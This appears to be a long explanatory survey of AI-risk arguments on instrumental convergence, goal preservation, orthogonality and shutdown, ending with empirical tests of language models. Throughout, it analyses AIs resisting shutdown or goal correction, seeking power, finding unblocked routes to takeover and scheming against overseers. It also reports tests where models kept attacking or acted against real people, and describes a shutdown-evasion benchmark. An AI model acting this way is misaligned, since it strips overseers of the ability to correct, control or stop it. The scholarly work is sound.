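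People will also want some systems to do long jobs, like making money over ten years. Carlsmith accepts this, but distinguishes it from optimising the entire future of the universe, and doubts that there is much commercial demand for an AI that does that. He also hopes that a system with a ten-year job would pursue the outcome only because it was instructed to, so that another copy with different instructions would not try to make the money.

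Carlsmith's essay is partly a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect superintelligence built with anything like current techniques to take over the world. They argue that an AI with a huge mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, so the mixture as a whole can never be fully satisfied and the AI could always do slightly better with more matter and energy.

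Carlsmith is not convinced that AIs will have so many different desires. But his main objection is that one open-ended desire gives an AI only some reason to take over. Its choice also depends on how satisfied it is with its best peaceful option, how much it dislikes the means it would have to use, and how much it wants to avoid failing. A tiny amount of ambition is enough to decide the choice only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI. This may be true of a superintelligence that could succeed easily in many different ways, but Carlsmith thinks it is much less likely for the less powerful systems that come first.

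### Refusing to use certain means

An agent that dislikes a means can weigh that dislike against the benefits, like the paperclip agent that disliked disempowering humanity as much as losing X paperclips. Or it can refuse, ruling out the means before it compares its other options. Suppose an AI that makes money for its owner counts committing fraud as equal to losing ten million dollars. It will turn down a fraud that brings in five million dollars but commit one that brings in a billion, while an AI that refuses to commit fraud will turn down both.

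A refusal of this kind restricts the agent's own present actions, which is different from wanting the world to contain less of something. As Carlsmith explains, an agent that refuses to lie won't tell a lie now, even if its honesty will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. An agent that wanted to minimise the number of lies in the world would tell the one lie to prevent the five. It would also have a strong reason to take control of every newspaper, so this goal could lead it to seek power.

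Carlsmith wants an AI's obedience to work like this refusal to lie. The system would check whether each possible action follows its instructions and reject those that don't. It would obey an order to shut down, even though it could then never obey another instruction, because it isn't trying to maximise how much it obeys.

The mathematical version of a cost that nothing can outweigh is a lexicographic utility, which ranks options the way a dictionary ranks words. Give each option two scores, s for respecting a shutdown instruction and t for doing the task. Then

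(s₁, t₁) beats (s₂, t₂) if s₁ > s₂, or if s₁ = s₂ and t₁ > t₂.

The task score only breaks ties, so no amount of success at the task can make up for ignoring the instruction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends utilities of this type as a way to build a robot that is useful and will also let people switch it off. It argues that if the robot simply adds up its scores, designers can't get both properties unless the value of shutting down depends on whether the person has asked for it.

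Carlsmith guesses that absolute bans are a bad idea, largely because of how they work under uncertainty. For example, a delivery robot's first priority might be never to injure anyone. If it has a one in a billion chance of injuring somebody when it drives out of the depot, and a one in two billion chance when it stays parked, it will stay parked, because any difference in the risk of injury takes priority over delivering the parcels. It might then look for ways to make the depot safer. Like the agent with 32 paperclips, it can always become a little more certain of success, and more resources would help.

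You could fix this by having the robot ignore any risk below one in a million. But a robot that takes a million separate risks of that size has about a 63% chance of injuring somebody. Absolute bans can also conflict with each other, though Carlsmith notes that this isn't a problem if the agent can always safely do nothing. He concludes that constraints should have a large but finite weight, enough to outweigh the attractions of power but not so much that the system is too cautious to be useful.

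Even a constraint with the right weight rules out only the actions it covers. Carlsmith describes the "nearest unblocked neighbor" worry that an AI with a strong reason to gain power will look for a route its constraints don't forbid. For example, if there are a thousand ways to take over the world and three hundred involve lying, an AI that never lies still has seven hundred left. According to Carlsmith, the traditional argument for AI risk implies that even an AI with ideal human scruples would find a way to take over without violating them. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, likewise argues that an advanced AI that followed a standard morality of duties and prohibitions would not necessarily be especially safe.

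A ban also has to cover what the agent builds, because an AI that is averse to lying could create a second AI that isn't. Carlsmith thinks a system that has really learned to reject attempts to escape human control would probably also reject building another AI for that purpose.

He hopes, in part, that limiting what a system can do will keep the number of routes small. He also suspects that constraints tolerate small errors better than goals do, and compares this to image recognition. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still pick out the cats in a set of unfamiliar photographs, but the oddness would matter much more if you asked it for the most catlike image possible. A constraint usually only requires the system to recognise a forbidden act, whereas a superintelligence pursuing an open-ended goal pushes its concept of that goal to an extreme.

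A commenter on Carlsmith's essay was less hopeful, arguing that people will mostly train AI to get results, so its main planning will aim at results and work against its scruples, which will form a sort of outer shell. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises a similar worry, that when an AI has both desires about outcomes and desires to be honest or helpful, the first will eventually "squash" the second. Neither argument shows that this must happen, since plenty of people pursue ambitious plans for decades without coming to see honesty as an obstacle. But nobody has tested human scruples in someone who could easily take over the world. Carlsmith himself says that relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to reject such opportunities "seems extremely dangerous".

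### Whether a capable agent must maximise expected utility

The agent that keeps checking its paperclips does so because it maximises expected utility. If a superintelligence doesn't have to maximise expected utility, perhaps it doesn't have to be so relentless. The usual argument that it must maximise expected utility relies on what philosophers call money pumps, which are traps like Omohundro's circular trip between cities.

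John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money-pump arguments as the most extensive case for the axioms. Gustafsson argues for completeness first and then relies on it to argue for the other three.

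A money pump argument for completeness starts with an agent that has booked a seaside holiday with breakfast included. It prefers this to the same holiday without breakfast, but it can't rank either against a holiday in the mountains.

1. Somebody offers to swap its seaside holiday for the mountains. It has no preference against this, so it may accept.
2. Somebody then offers to swap the mountains for the seaside holiday without breakfast. It has no preference against this either, so again it may accept.
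3. It now has the holiday it started with, minus the breakfast.

An agent that was exactly indifferent between the mountains and the seaside with breakfast would avoid the trap. It would prefer the mountains to the seaside *without* breakfast, so it would turn down the second swap. The trap works on an agent whose preferences have a gap, so that it still prefers neither option after one is slightly improved.

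Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, says that no theorem proves that an agent must act like an expected utility maximiser to avoid pursuing strategies that are worse than others available to it. Writers on AI safety often claim that such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did prove a theorem, but it doesn't show that violating one of its axioms leads to losses. Money-pump arguments do conclude this, but they need extra assumptions that may be false.

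The argument in the holiday case assumes that the agent ignores what it has already given up. Suppose instead that the agent never accepts an option worse than one it previously turned down. It can still swap the seaside for the mountains, but it will then refuse the seaside holiday without breakfast, because it has already turned down the one with breakfast. It avoids that loss without having to decide whether it likes mountains better than the sea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes how Petersen (2023) developed this into a general rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

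Critics of this reply say that the rule fills the gap in the agent's preferences. After the first swap, the agent behaves exactly as if it preferred the mountains to the seaside without breakfast, so it is hard to see how its preferences are still incomplete. This objection has some force, but the rule fills the gap only after the agent has made a choice. If someone had first offered it a free choice between those two holidays, it might have taken either. No single utility function over the three holidays describes that pattern. A function that ranks whole histories, including every offer and refusal, can always describe it, but such a function exists for any behaviour and therefore predicts nothing.

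Machines also won't necessarily do what rationality requires. Thornley notes that people outside AI safety usually use money pumps to argue that agents *ought* to satisfy an axiom, whereas people in AI safety use them to predict that sufficiently advanced AI *will*. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that the predictive version fails. He thinks that even if we expect an advanced AI to avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that it will act as if it maximises expected utility.

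Carlsmith adds that the size of the losses matters. People who want to get ahead in life generally gain more from going to the gym or taking a public speaking class than from making themselves immune to clever bookmakers. An AI under pressure to perform well may similarly have more urgent things to fix. He also points out that the theorems don't involve time. An agent that cares a lot today about not lying today, and tomorrow about not lying tomorrow, may have consistent preferences at each moment. The theorems don't require it to pursue the same utility function on both days.

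Incomplete preferences create a problem of their own, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes. Suppose an agent can't rank either ten apples or ten oranges against a basket containing four of each. If it has to choose between the basket and a coin toss for ten apples or ten oranges, then under the usual theory of incomplete preferences it should prefer the coin toss, which yields five of each on average. But however the coin lands, the agent gets something it doesn't prefer to the basket. The paper proves that conflicts like this are unavoidable when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, unless we give up the independence axiom (roughly, that mixing two lotteries with the same third one shouldn't change which you prefer), which it recommends doing.

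So an advanced AI could have incomplete preferences without being easy to swindle, which could matter for shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains Thornley's 2024 theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it plans by working backwards from its last choice. Such an agent acts on any preference it has between what it expects if someone presses the button and what it expects if nobody does. It will prevent shutdown if it thinks it can achieve more while running, and cause shutdown if it thinks it would do better switched off.

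An agent with no preference between being shut down and staying on would have no such reason to cause or prevent its own shutdown, and Thornley has proposed building agents that lack this preference. Developers would have to design this in deliberately. An agent that can't compare apples with oranges may still clearly prefer to stay switched on, and it could seek money and computing power as eagerly as any maximiser. The objections to money-pump arguments therefore remove one reason for thinking that every superintelligence must be relentless, but they don't make any particular superintelligence less relentless.

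### Instrumental goals that an agent can drop

A capable agent should also be good at noticing when an instrumental goal has stopped helping. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes an event's instrumental value as depending on the future the agent expects to follow from it. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that people don't usually drive to the shop for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. Bostrom says that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, and that goal preservation applies only to its final goals. An agent that wants power only as a means should therefore stop gathering it once more would not be worth the effort.

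John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, go further and argue that instrumental goals come with built-in limits. Someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if the baker first has to go out and buy cocoa, an oven that melts during the trip ruins the plan, and so does breaking the eggs in the rush to the shop. Getting cocoa is worth doing only if the baker can still make the cake afterwards.

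These limits cover more in a restaurant, where a chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow and shares the kitchen with other chefs. So the chef avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools, and puts the eggs back where others will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money are convergent instrumental goals here, since nearly every dish needs them. A chef whose final goal was a single cake might take them all at once, but one who bakes the cake for the sake of the restaurant leaves plenty for everyone else, and may even clean a counter that somebody else is about to use.

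This picture is appealing because it reverses the usual argument, since the same facts that give one chef a reason to seize plates give another a reason to leave them alone. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to corrigibility, which in AI research means a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The second chef needs no separate rule to stay out of the other chefs' way or to be easy for them to understand.

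But the chefs all want the restaurant to succeed. Wentworth and Lorell admit that such a chef might be happy to ruin a taxi driver in another city. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted paperclips would take good care of its own factories but might be happy to ruin the rest of us.

Their suggested solution is a system that avoids interfering with convergent instrumental goals anywhere in the world. Since nearly everybody needs things like money and space, this would keep it out of most people's way, whatever their goals. They also wonder whether a mind could have only considerate, instrumental goals of this kind, with no final goal. This is a proposal for research, and they don't claim to know how to build such a mind. An agent that already has a final goal has no obvious reason to behave like this, because it can't spend the money it leaves for the taxi driver.

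Flexible planning can also add to the danger. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might pursue its instrumental goals in ways that would never occur to us, perhaps using physics that nobody has discovered yet. Designers can block only the dangerous means they have thought of. An agent that picks the best of the remaining plans may therefore choose one that is dangerous in a way no one foresaw, even if it doesn't resent the rules or look for loopholes.

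A better planner also finds harmless plans that a worse one would miss. Suppose an agent's best dangerous plan is worth 100 to it, and the best harmless plan it can find is worth 60. It will choose the harmless plan only if its aversion to causing harm counts for more than 40. If it plans better and finds a harmless plan worth 99, an aversion of 2 is enough. Greater flexibility could therefore make an agent with only a mild aversion to causing harm much safer. It doesn't help if the agent has no such aversion, and it helps little if the dangerous plan is worth a million times more than any harmless one, as may be the case for an agent with an open-ended goal and a real chance of taking over.

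### Power-seeking without a purpose

All of this assumes that an agent seeks power because it expects power to help it achieve something. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training could produce systems that seek power even when they don't expect it to help. One possible cause is persona selection. On this view, a language model learns to imitate many characters and training brings out one of them, which might happen to be power-hungry. Another possible cause is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. If acquiring passwords and computing power often helped a system earn rewards, it might keep collecting them where they are no use to it. People can form habits in much the same way, as when someone who saved to escape poverty can't stop once they have escaped it.

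Turner had described something similar in *Intrinsic power-seeking* (2024), where the parts of a trained system that push it towards power are "just seeking power, just 'cuz", rather than carrying out some larger plan.

Taylor thinks this would be especially dangerous in a system with very uneven abilities. It might be excellent at tasks with a clear, checkable result, such as hacking, but bad at judging whether a successful hack would advance a larger plan. It could then skillfully break into a power station as the first step of a plan whose second step was hopeless. A rational agent with a one in a million chance of taking over the world would usually wait for better odds or give up, as the break-even calculation implies. The uneven system would go ahead, and although it would fail to take over, it could do a lot of damage in the attempt.

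Taylor therefore expects this danger to arrive earlier than the risk from AIs that seek power rationally, and recommends paying more attention to limiting what systems can do. The argument rests on illustrative scenarios, so it is better evidence that this could happen than of how likely it is. It also doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, so someone could accept everything Gallow, Thorstad and Sharadin say about the inference from usefulness to pursuit and still worry about a system that never reasons that way.

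Greater intelligence might end the power-seeking if it is only a habit, since a better planner would notice that it didn't help achieve its goals. But training might instead have made the system value power for its own sake. In that case, learning that power was useless for its other goals would give it no reason to stop.

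## Whether a superintelligence would question its goals

Several kinds of reasoning could count as a superintelligence questioning its goals. A machine that makes paperclips might ask whether a second steelworks is worth buying, whether paperclips are worth making at all, or whether to let its engineers change its goal to making staples. The instrumental convergence thesis already assumes that the machine asks the first question. An agent has instrumental goals only because it compares means, so an agent that never did this wouldn't seek power as a means to anything. The comparison may come out against the steelworks, as it did in some of the break-even calculations, but the machine would still be reasoning in the way the thesis describes.

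Doubts about paperclips themselves are a bigger problem for the thesis. If a superintelligence would examine its final goal, find it pointless and choose a better one, we could no longer assume that it might have almost any goal, and the goals it chose might give it no reason to harm anyone. The engineers' request matters because Bostrom lists goal preservation as a convergent instrumental goal. If a rational agent doesn't have to protect its final goals, it has one less reason to resist people who want to correct it.

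### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for worrying about superintelligence uses the word "intelligence" in two ways. They reconstruct the case like this:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
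3. So superintelligent AI threatens the survival of humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if we read each one charitably. The first is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, but at a higher level. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and these presumably include thinking about ethics. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. Because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "feathers are light" and "nothing light is dark" don't imply that no feather is dark. If the word has the same meaning in both premises, Müller and Cannon think one of them becomes false.

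Müller and Cannon argue that using the instrumental meaning in both places would not repair the argument. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, they reply, and threaten nobody because they know nothing about the world beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only because it can also think about electricity, money and the people who might unplug it. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to consider a wider context as a central part of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child can use it to see that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, whereas a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war.

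Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program and list the thoughts that people who worry about AI seem to think it could have. It could realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, so it should rob a bank to get the money. It could also realise that it can't win if it is turned off. But these people seem to assume it couldn't realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. They argue that a machine that can consider robbing a bank in order to win should also be able to ask whether winning is worth it.

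They accept that a very capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They also acknowledge that they may have made a mistake. But they think the standard argument needs a notion of intelligence broad enough to let a machine take over the world and narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection, and they doubt that there is one.

### Better by what standard?

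A defender of the argument could say that a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals, could but wouldn't, would reflect on them but never revise them, or would revise them but fail to act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon think all four suggestions look weak, because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever humans can. He also agrees that it would act on any revised goals, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks it is unclear how often it would reflect on its final goals, but he expects it to revise them rarely, if ever, outside some special situations.

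His reason is that you can't decide whether one goal is better than another without a standard. Suppose a paperclip maker considers devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead. It still has its original goal, so it judges each choice by how many paperclips would result. If it expects to make a trillion by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it keeps its goal. Greater intelligence would make those estimates more accurate, but it wouldn't change the standard.

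Häggström answers the list of forbidden thoughts similarly. Calling a thought accessible to a machine can mean that the machine is able to consider it or that the machine would conclude it is true. A superintelligence can certainly consider whether the moon consists of green cheese, and its intelligence will lead it to conclude that the moon does not. A machine that cares only about Go can likewise consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For that machine, negative utility means fewer wins, so if everything else is equal, including the number of wins, it will correctly judge the claim to be false. Häggström suggests that humans change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want. He thinks the nearest human equivalent to the single-minded machine is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for heroin.

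The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that changed course for this reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, which is part of the theory he is defending.

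Although the argument is circular, it works for an agent with one precise final goal. It works less well for an agent with several vague ones. Müller and Cannon point out that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. An agent that wants to be honest, help people and finish its work can judge each of these goals by the others, so its current goals may give it reason to revise one of them. Bostrom thinks that humans often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are, and that some people change their goals to make them more consistent. So an agent could change its goals a great deal even if it judged every change by its current goals.

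Whether a superintelligence would resemble the paperclip maker or a person in this respect depends on how people build it. The orthogonality thesis shows at most that the paperclip maker is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by treating what is possible as likely.

Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity seems weaker. To escape human control, a machine would need very broad skills, including the ability to predict people. It would probably have to understand ethics too, since people act on ethical beliefs. But it could use all of this to pursue a goal it never seriously doubted. Häggström even treats all intelligence as instrumental, because he can't think of any part of it that wouldn't serve some goal.

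### Keeping a goal and giving one up

Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to preserve its present goals because it will do more to achieve them if it keeps them. But he also lists four factors that could lead an agent to change its final goals deliberately.

An agent may have reason to change its final goals if others can see them and decide how to treat it accordingly. For example, it might make promise-keeping a final goal so that others will trade with it. It may also want to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about what its goals are. It can have a final goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. And it may drop part of its utility function to save space. Suppose a paperclip maker has detailed preferences about how to rank paperclips made from some exotic metal. If storing those preferences means making ten fewer paperclips a year, and there is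 a one-in-a-billion chance each year that they will save it a million paperclips, their expected benefit is a thousandth of a paperclip a year, so it should delete them.

Häggström gives a more dramatic example. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maker, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the paperclip maker refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maker works out which choice leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. It stops caring about paperclips for the sake of paperclips. (Häggström notes that this works under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under a newer one designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail.)

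Bostrom gives the human example of someone who decides to have a child. They may not particularly like children, but they can predict that they will come to love this one for its own sake. Perhaps they already value becoming someone who cares about another person in that way, or perhaps they want the experience and social role of a parent, and the change in their goals comes with it.

In all these cases, the agent approves the change by its existing standards. The exceptions show that goal preservation is only a tendency, but they give limited reassurance to people who want to correct a superintelligence. The kidnapper succeeded because it could destroy the paperclip maker and could also offer it a mountain of paperclips, whereas people might be unable to destroy a superintelligence or offer it enough of what it wants.

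Goal preservation could also slow the development of AI. *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (frmsaul, 2026) starts from an argument that AIs would hesitate to build more capable successors, for fear that the successors would have different goals. frmsaul finds this possible but can easily imagine AIs building them anyway. Humans may have unusually narrow values, so a future missing just one thing they care about could still be terrible. An AI with wider values could accept a successor whose goals were only roughly like its own.

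### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the argument for goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that means-rationality never forbids an agent from abandoning a goal.

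Their example is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She never fails to achieve the goal while she has it, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday.

This fits the wide-scope view, one account of what instrumental rationality requires. Suppose you want to get fit and believe you must exercise to do so, but don't intend to exercise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, the wide-scope view lets you become coherent again by intending to exercise, giving up the goal of getting fit, or giving up the belief that exercise is necessary. Critics object that these options are not equally rational, and that giving up the belief seems worse than either of the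 others.

The natural objection to Ronya's case is that she could see on Monday what would happen on Tuesday. A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* made this objection more precise with a simplified version of another example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on day one, she will stop wanting this and leave the wall unfinished. The critic says that if she decides not to press the button, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that this requires pressing the button.

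Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure you will lack the means to your goal later, as Marian would by throwing away the paint. But they think giving up the goal itself is different, because once Marian no longer has it, an unpainted wall isn't a failure to achieve any goal of hers.

This is hard to accept in Marian's case. On the first day she wants a blue wall, and losing interest in the color won't make the wall blue. Her reason to press the button seems to be the same as her reason to keep the paint. The timing argument fits some other goals better. Someone who wants an ice cream doesn't usually mind losing the craving on the way to the shop. But a mother who wants her children to be safe would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about them, even if she knew she would never regret taking it.

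The difference lies in how an agent scores a future in which it will want something else. Write V₀ for the utility function an agent has today, V₁ for the one it will have tomorrow, and so on, with s₀, s₁ and so on for the state of the world on each day. An agent that scores the whole future by today's goal maximises

V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

whereas an agent that scores each day by the goal it will have on that day maximises

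V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for ten days. If it spends part of today protecting its goal, it will make 99 paperclips instead of 100. Otherwise, its goal will change tomorrow and it will stop after the first ten.

| How the machine scores the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| Every day by today's goal | Protects its goal, for 99 paperclips instead of 10 |
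| Each day by the goal it has on that day | Adopts the easiest goal it can find |
| Today only | Leaves its goal unprotected, for 10 paperclips instead of 9 |

One commenter pointed out that a paper on self-modifying agents by Tom Everitt and colleagues had already concluded that an agent resists changes to its goal if it uses its current goal to evaluate the future. Several commenters suspected that Southan, Ward and Semler were thinking of an agent like those in the other two rows. Southan denied this and replied that an agent could use its current goal to evaluate the future and still regard failing at that goal as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has that goal.

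This reply seems to suit some goals better than others. If Ronya's only aim is to avoid failures, she has none whether she keeps the goal or drops it. But a machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips gives up 89 of them by letting that goal lapse, and it has to choose while it still has the goal.

Even if the timing argument succeeds, its practical implications are modest. Southan says that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and is usually rational, and that the paper doesn't predict what agents will do. The paper disputes the claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Bostrom can give up that claim and still hold that agents tend to do so. Gallow found this tendency, to a modest degree, in agents with random desires. Southan also thinks AIs could plausibly protect their goals for other reasons. One commenter thinks we will probably build AIs that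 protect their goals, because humans roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't.

### Whether knowing what is right would be enough

In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström assumes that the only standard a superintelligence could use is its own goal. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anybody's goals, perhaps it could use those, but it would also have to care about them. David Hume thought that a belief about what is good can't move anyone to act without a desire. Immanuel Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motivation to act on it.

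Häggström says three things would have to be true for morality to stop the paperclip maker. There must be objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He concedes that if it holds, most of his argument against Müller and Cannon fails. If only part of it holds, a Go program might recognize that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and carry on anyway because its goal is about Go.

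Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards the opposite view. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

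Dung argues that even the strongest internalism would not protect us. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give excellent advice, but feel no inclination to follow any of it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. Perhaps the professor uses "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong. In the same way, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung writes "is not comforting".

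A better hope is that learning to think well in general tends to produce genuine moral concern. This is a claim about how minds develop, so it needs evidence. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who takes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as a sign that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove a system's sensitivity to moral considerations without damaging its other abilities. Dung replies that a system could have every ability that moral reasoning requires and still lack the motive to act on it. Undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system needs particular final goals to acquire certain abilities.

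Existing systems offer some evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would question its goals. Engineers can use reinforcement learning to make a system very good at earning almost any reward, including one that makes no sense. Dung mentions game-playing systems that learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles. But Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

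Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them, or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing we would call beliefs or desires. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning how to satisfy it.

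If the Tall Order holds, a superintelligence would do what is right, but this might not be good for us. Häggström recounts that Bostrom, in his 2014 book, considers the possibility that maximising pleasure is the right thing to do. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to convert all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best design. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which it would leave us the Milky Way and convert everything else. Müller and Cannon think the view that human extinction would be ethically best has some merit, although they don't advocate it.

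There are also possibilities between every intelligent agent being drawn to one true morality and goals being free to settle anywhere. Häggström, who credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI reflects and might have several possible resting places. Designers would then have to find out which of these are good and start the AI close enough to one. If this is right, reflection would make the AI's final goal less arbitrary, but that goal would still depend heavily on where the AI started.

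### Language models that understand morality

According to Thorstad, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have stressed that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. Thorstad illustrates this using his conversation with GPT-4o about curing cancer.

A system's ability to understand what people mean does weaken one old reason for expecting dangerous goals, that designers would have to write down everything they care about and would leave something out. But this understanding helps only if the system is already trying to do what people mean. A system with other goals could use the same understanding to predict which of its actions would alarm its overseers. Knowing that an act is harmful also doesn't guarantee restraint. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed a 2026 security test,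 a model kept attacking its target even though, when asked separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

Better reasoning might even make matters worse. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) responds to a proposal that developers should make AIs better at conceptual reasoning, which is roughly the kind of thinking philosophy requires, for problems where you can't run an experiment or write a proof. Supporters want AIs to help with the harder questions in AI safety. They accept that the same skill could encourage scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from the people overseeing it, but they expect the benefit to safety to be larger.

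williawa expects the opposite. On this view, current AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and their weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops this from turning into scheming. The weakness has little to do with the abilities an AI would need to take over. Fixing it early would therefore bring coherently misaligned agents sooner, and leave people less time to get useful work on narrower tasks out of AIs that are still fairly safe.

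How much weight this worry deserves depends on whether the weakness holds misalignment back or safer motives do more to prevent it. But it is a useful counterpoint to Müller and Cannon, who expect a mind that reflects on its goals to be able to improve them. Training can leave a system with a jumble of habits and half-formed aims, and reflection is a way of deciding which to keep. A system that cares mostly about helping people might drop its habit of collecting passwords, but one that cares mostly about scoring well might instead drop its habit of deferring to people.

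## What AI systems have done when power or survival would help them

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can observe how one would reflect on its goals. But researchers have put many language models in situations where staying switched on, gaining access or escaping oversight would help them finish a task. In 2026, some models took such steps against real people and companies. The models were usually running as agents, meaning they could use tools and perform many actions without a person approving each one.

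It is hard to work out why a model acted as it did. Suppose an agent disables a timer that is about to switch off its computer. It may have reasoned that it needs the computer to finish its work. It may have a habit left over from training, where keeping computers running tended to earn rewards. It may be playing the role of a machine in a science fiction story, or it may have thought that its user cared more about the work than the timer. The instrumental convergence thesis is about the first of these explanations, but the agent's action is the same under all four, so the action alone can't show which is right.

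### Scoring what models write

Yufei He and colleagues released a benchmark called InstrumentalEval in 2025. As *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* describes it, the benchmark has 76 prompts of six types: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving people. The model writes an answer to each prompt, and another language model acts as judge, scoring the answer from 0 (no sign of the behaviour) to 1 (a clear case). The instrumental rate is the share of answers that reach the halfway mark:

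rate = (answers scoring 0.5 or more) / 76

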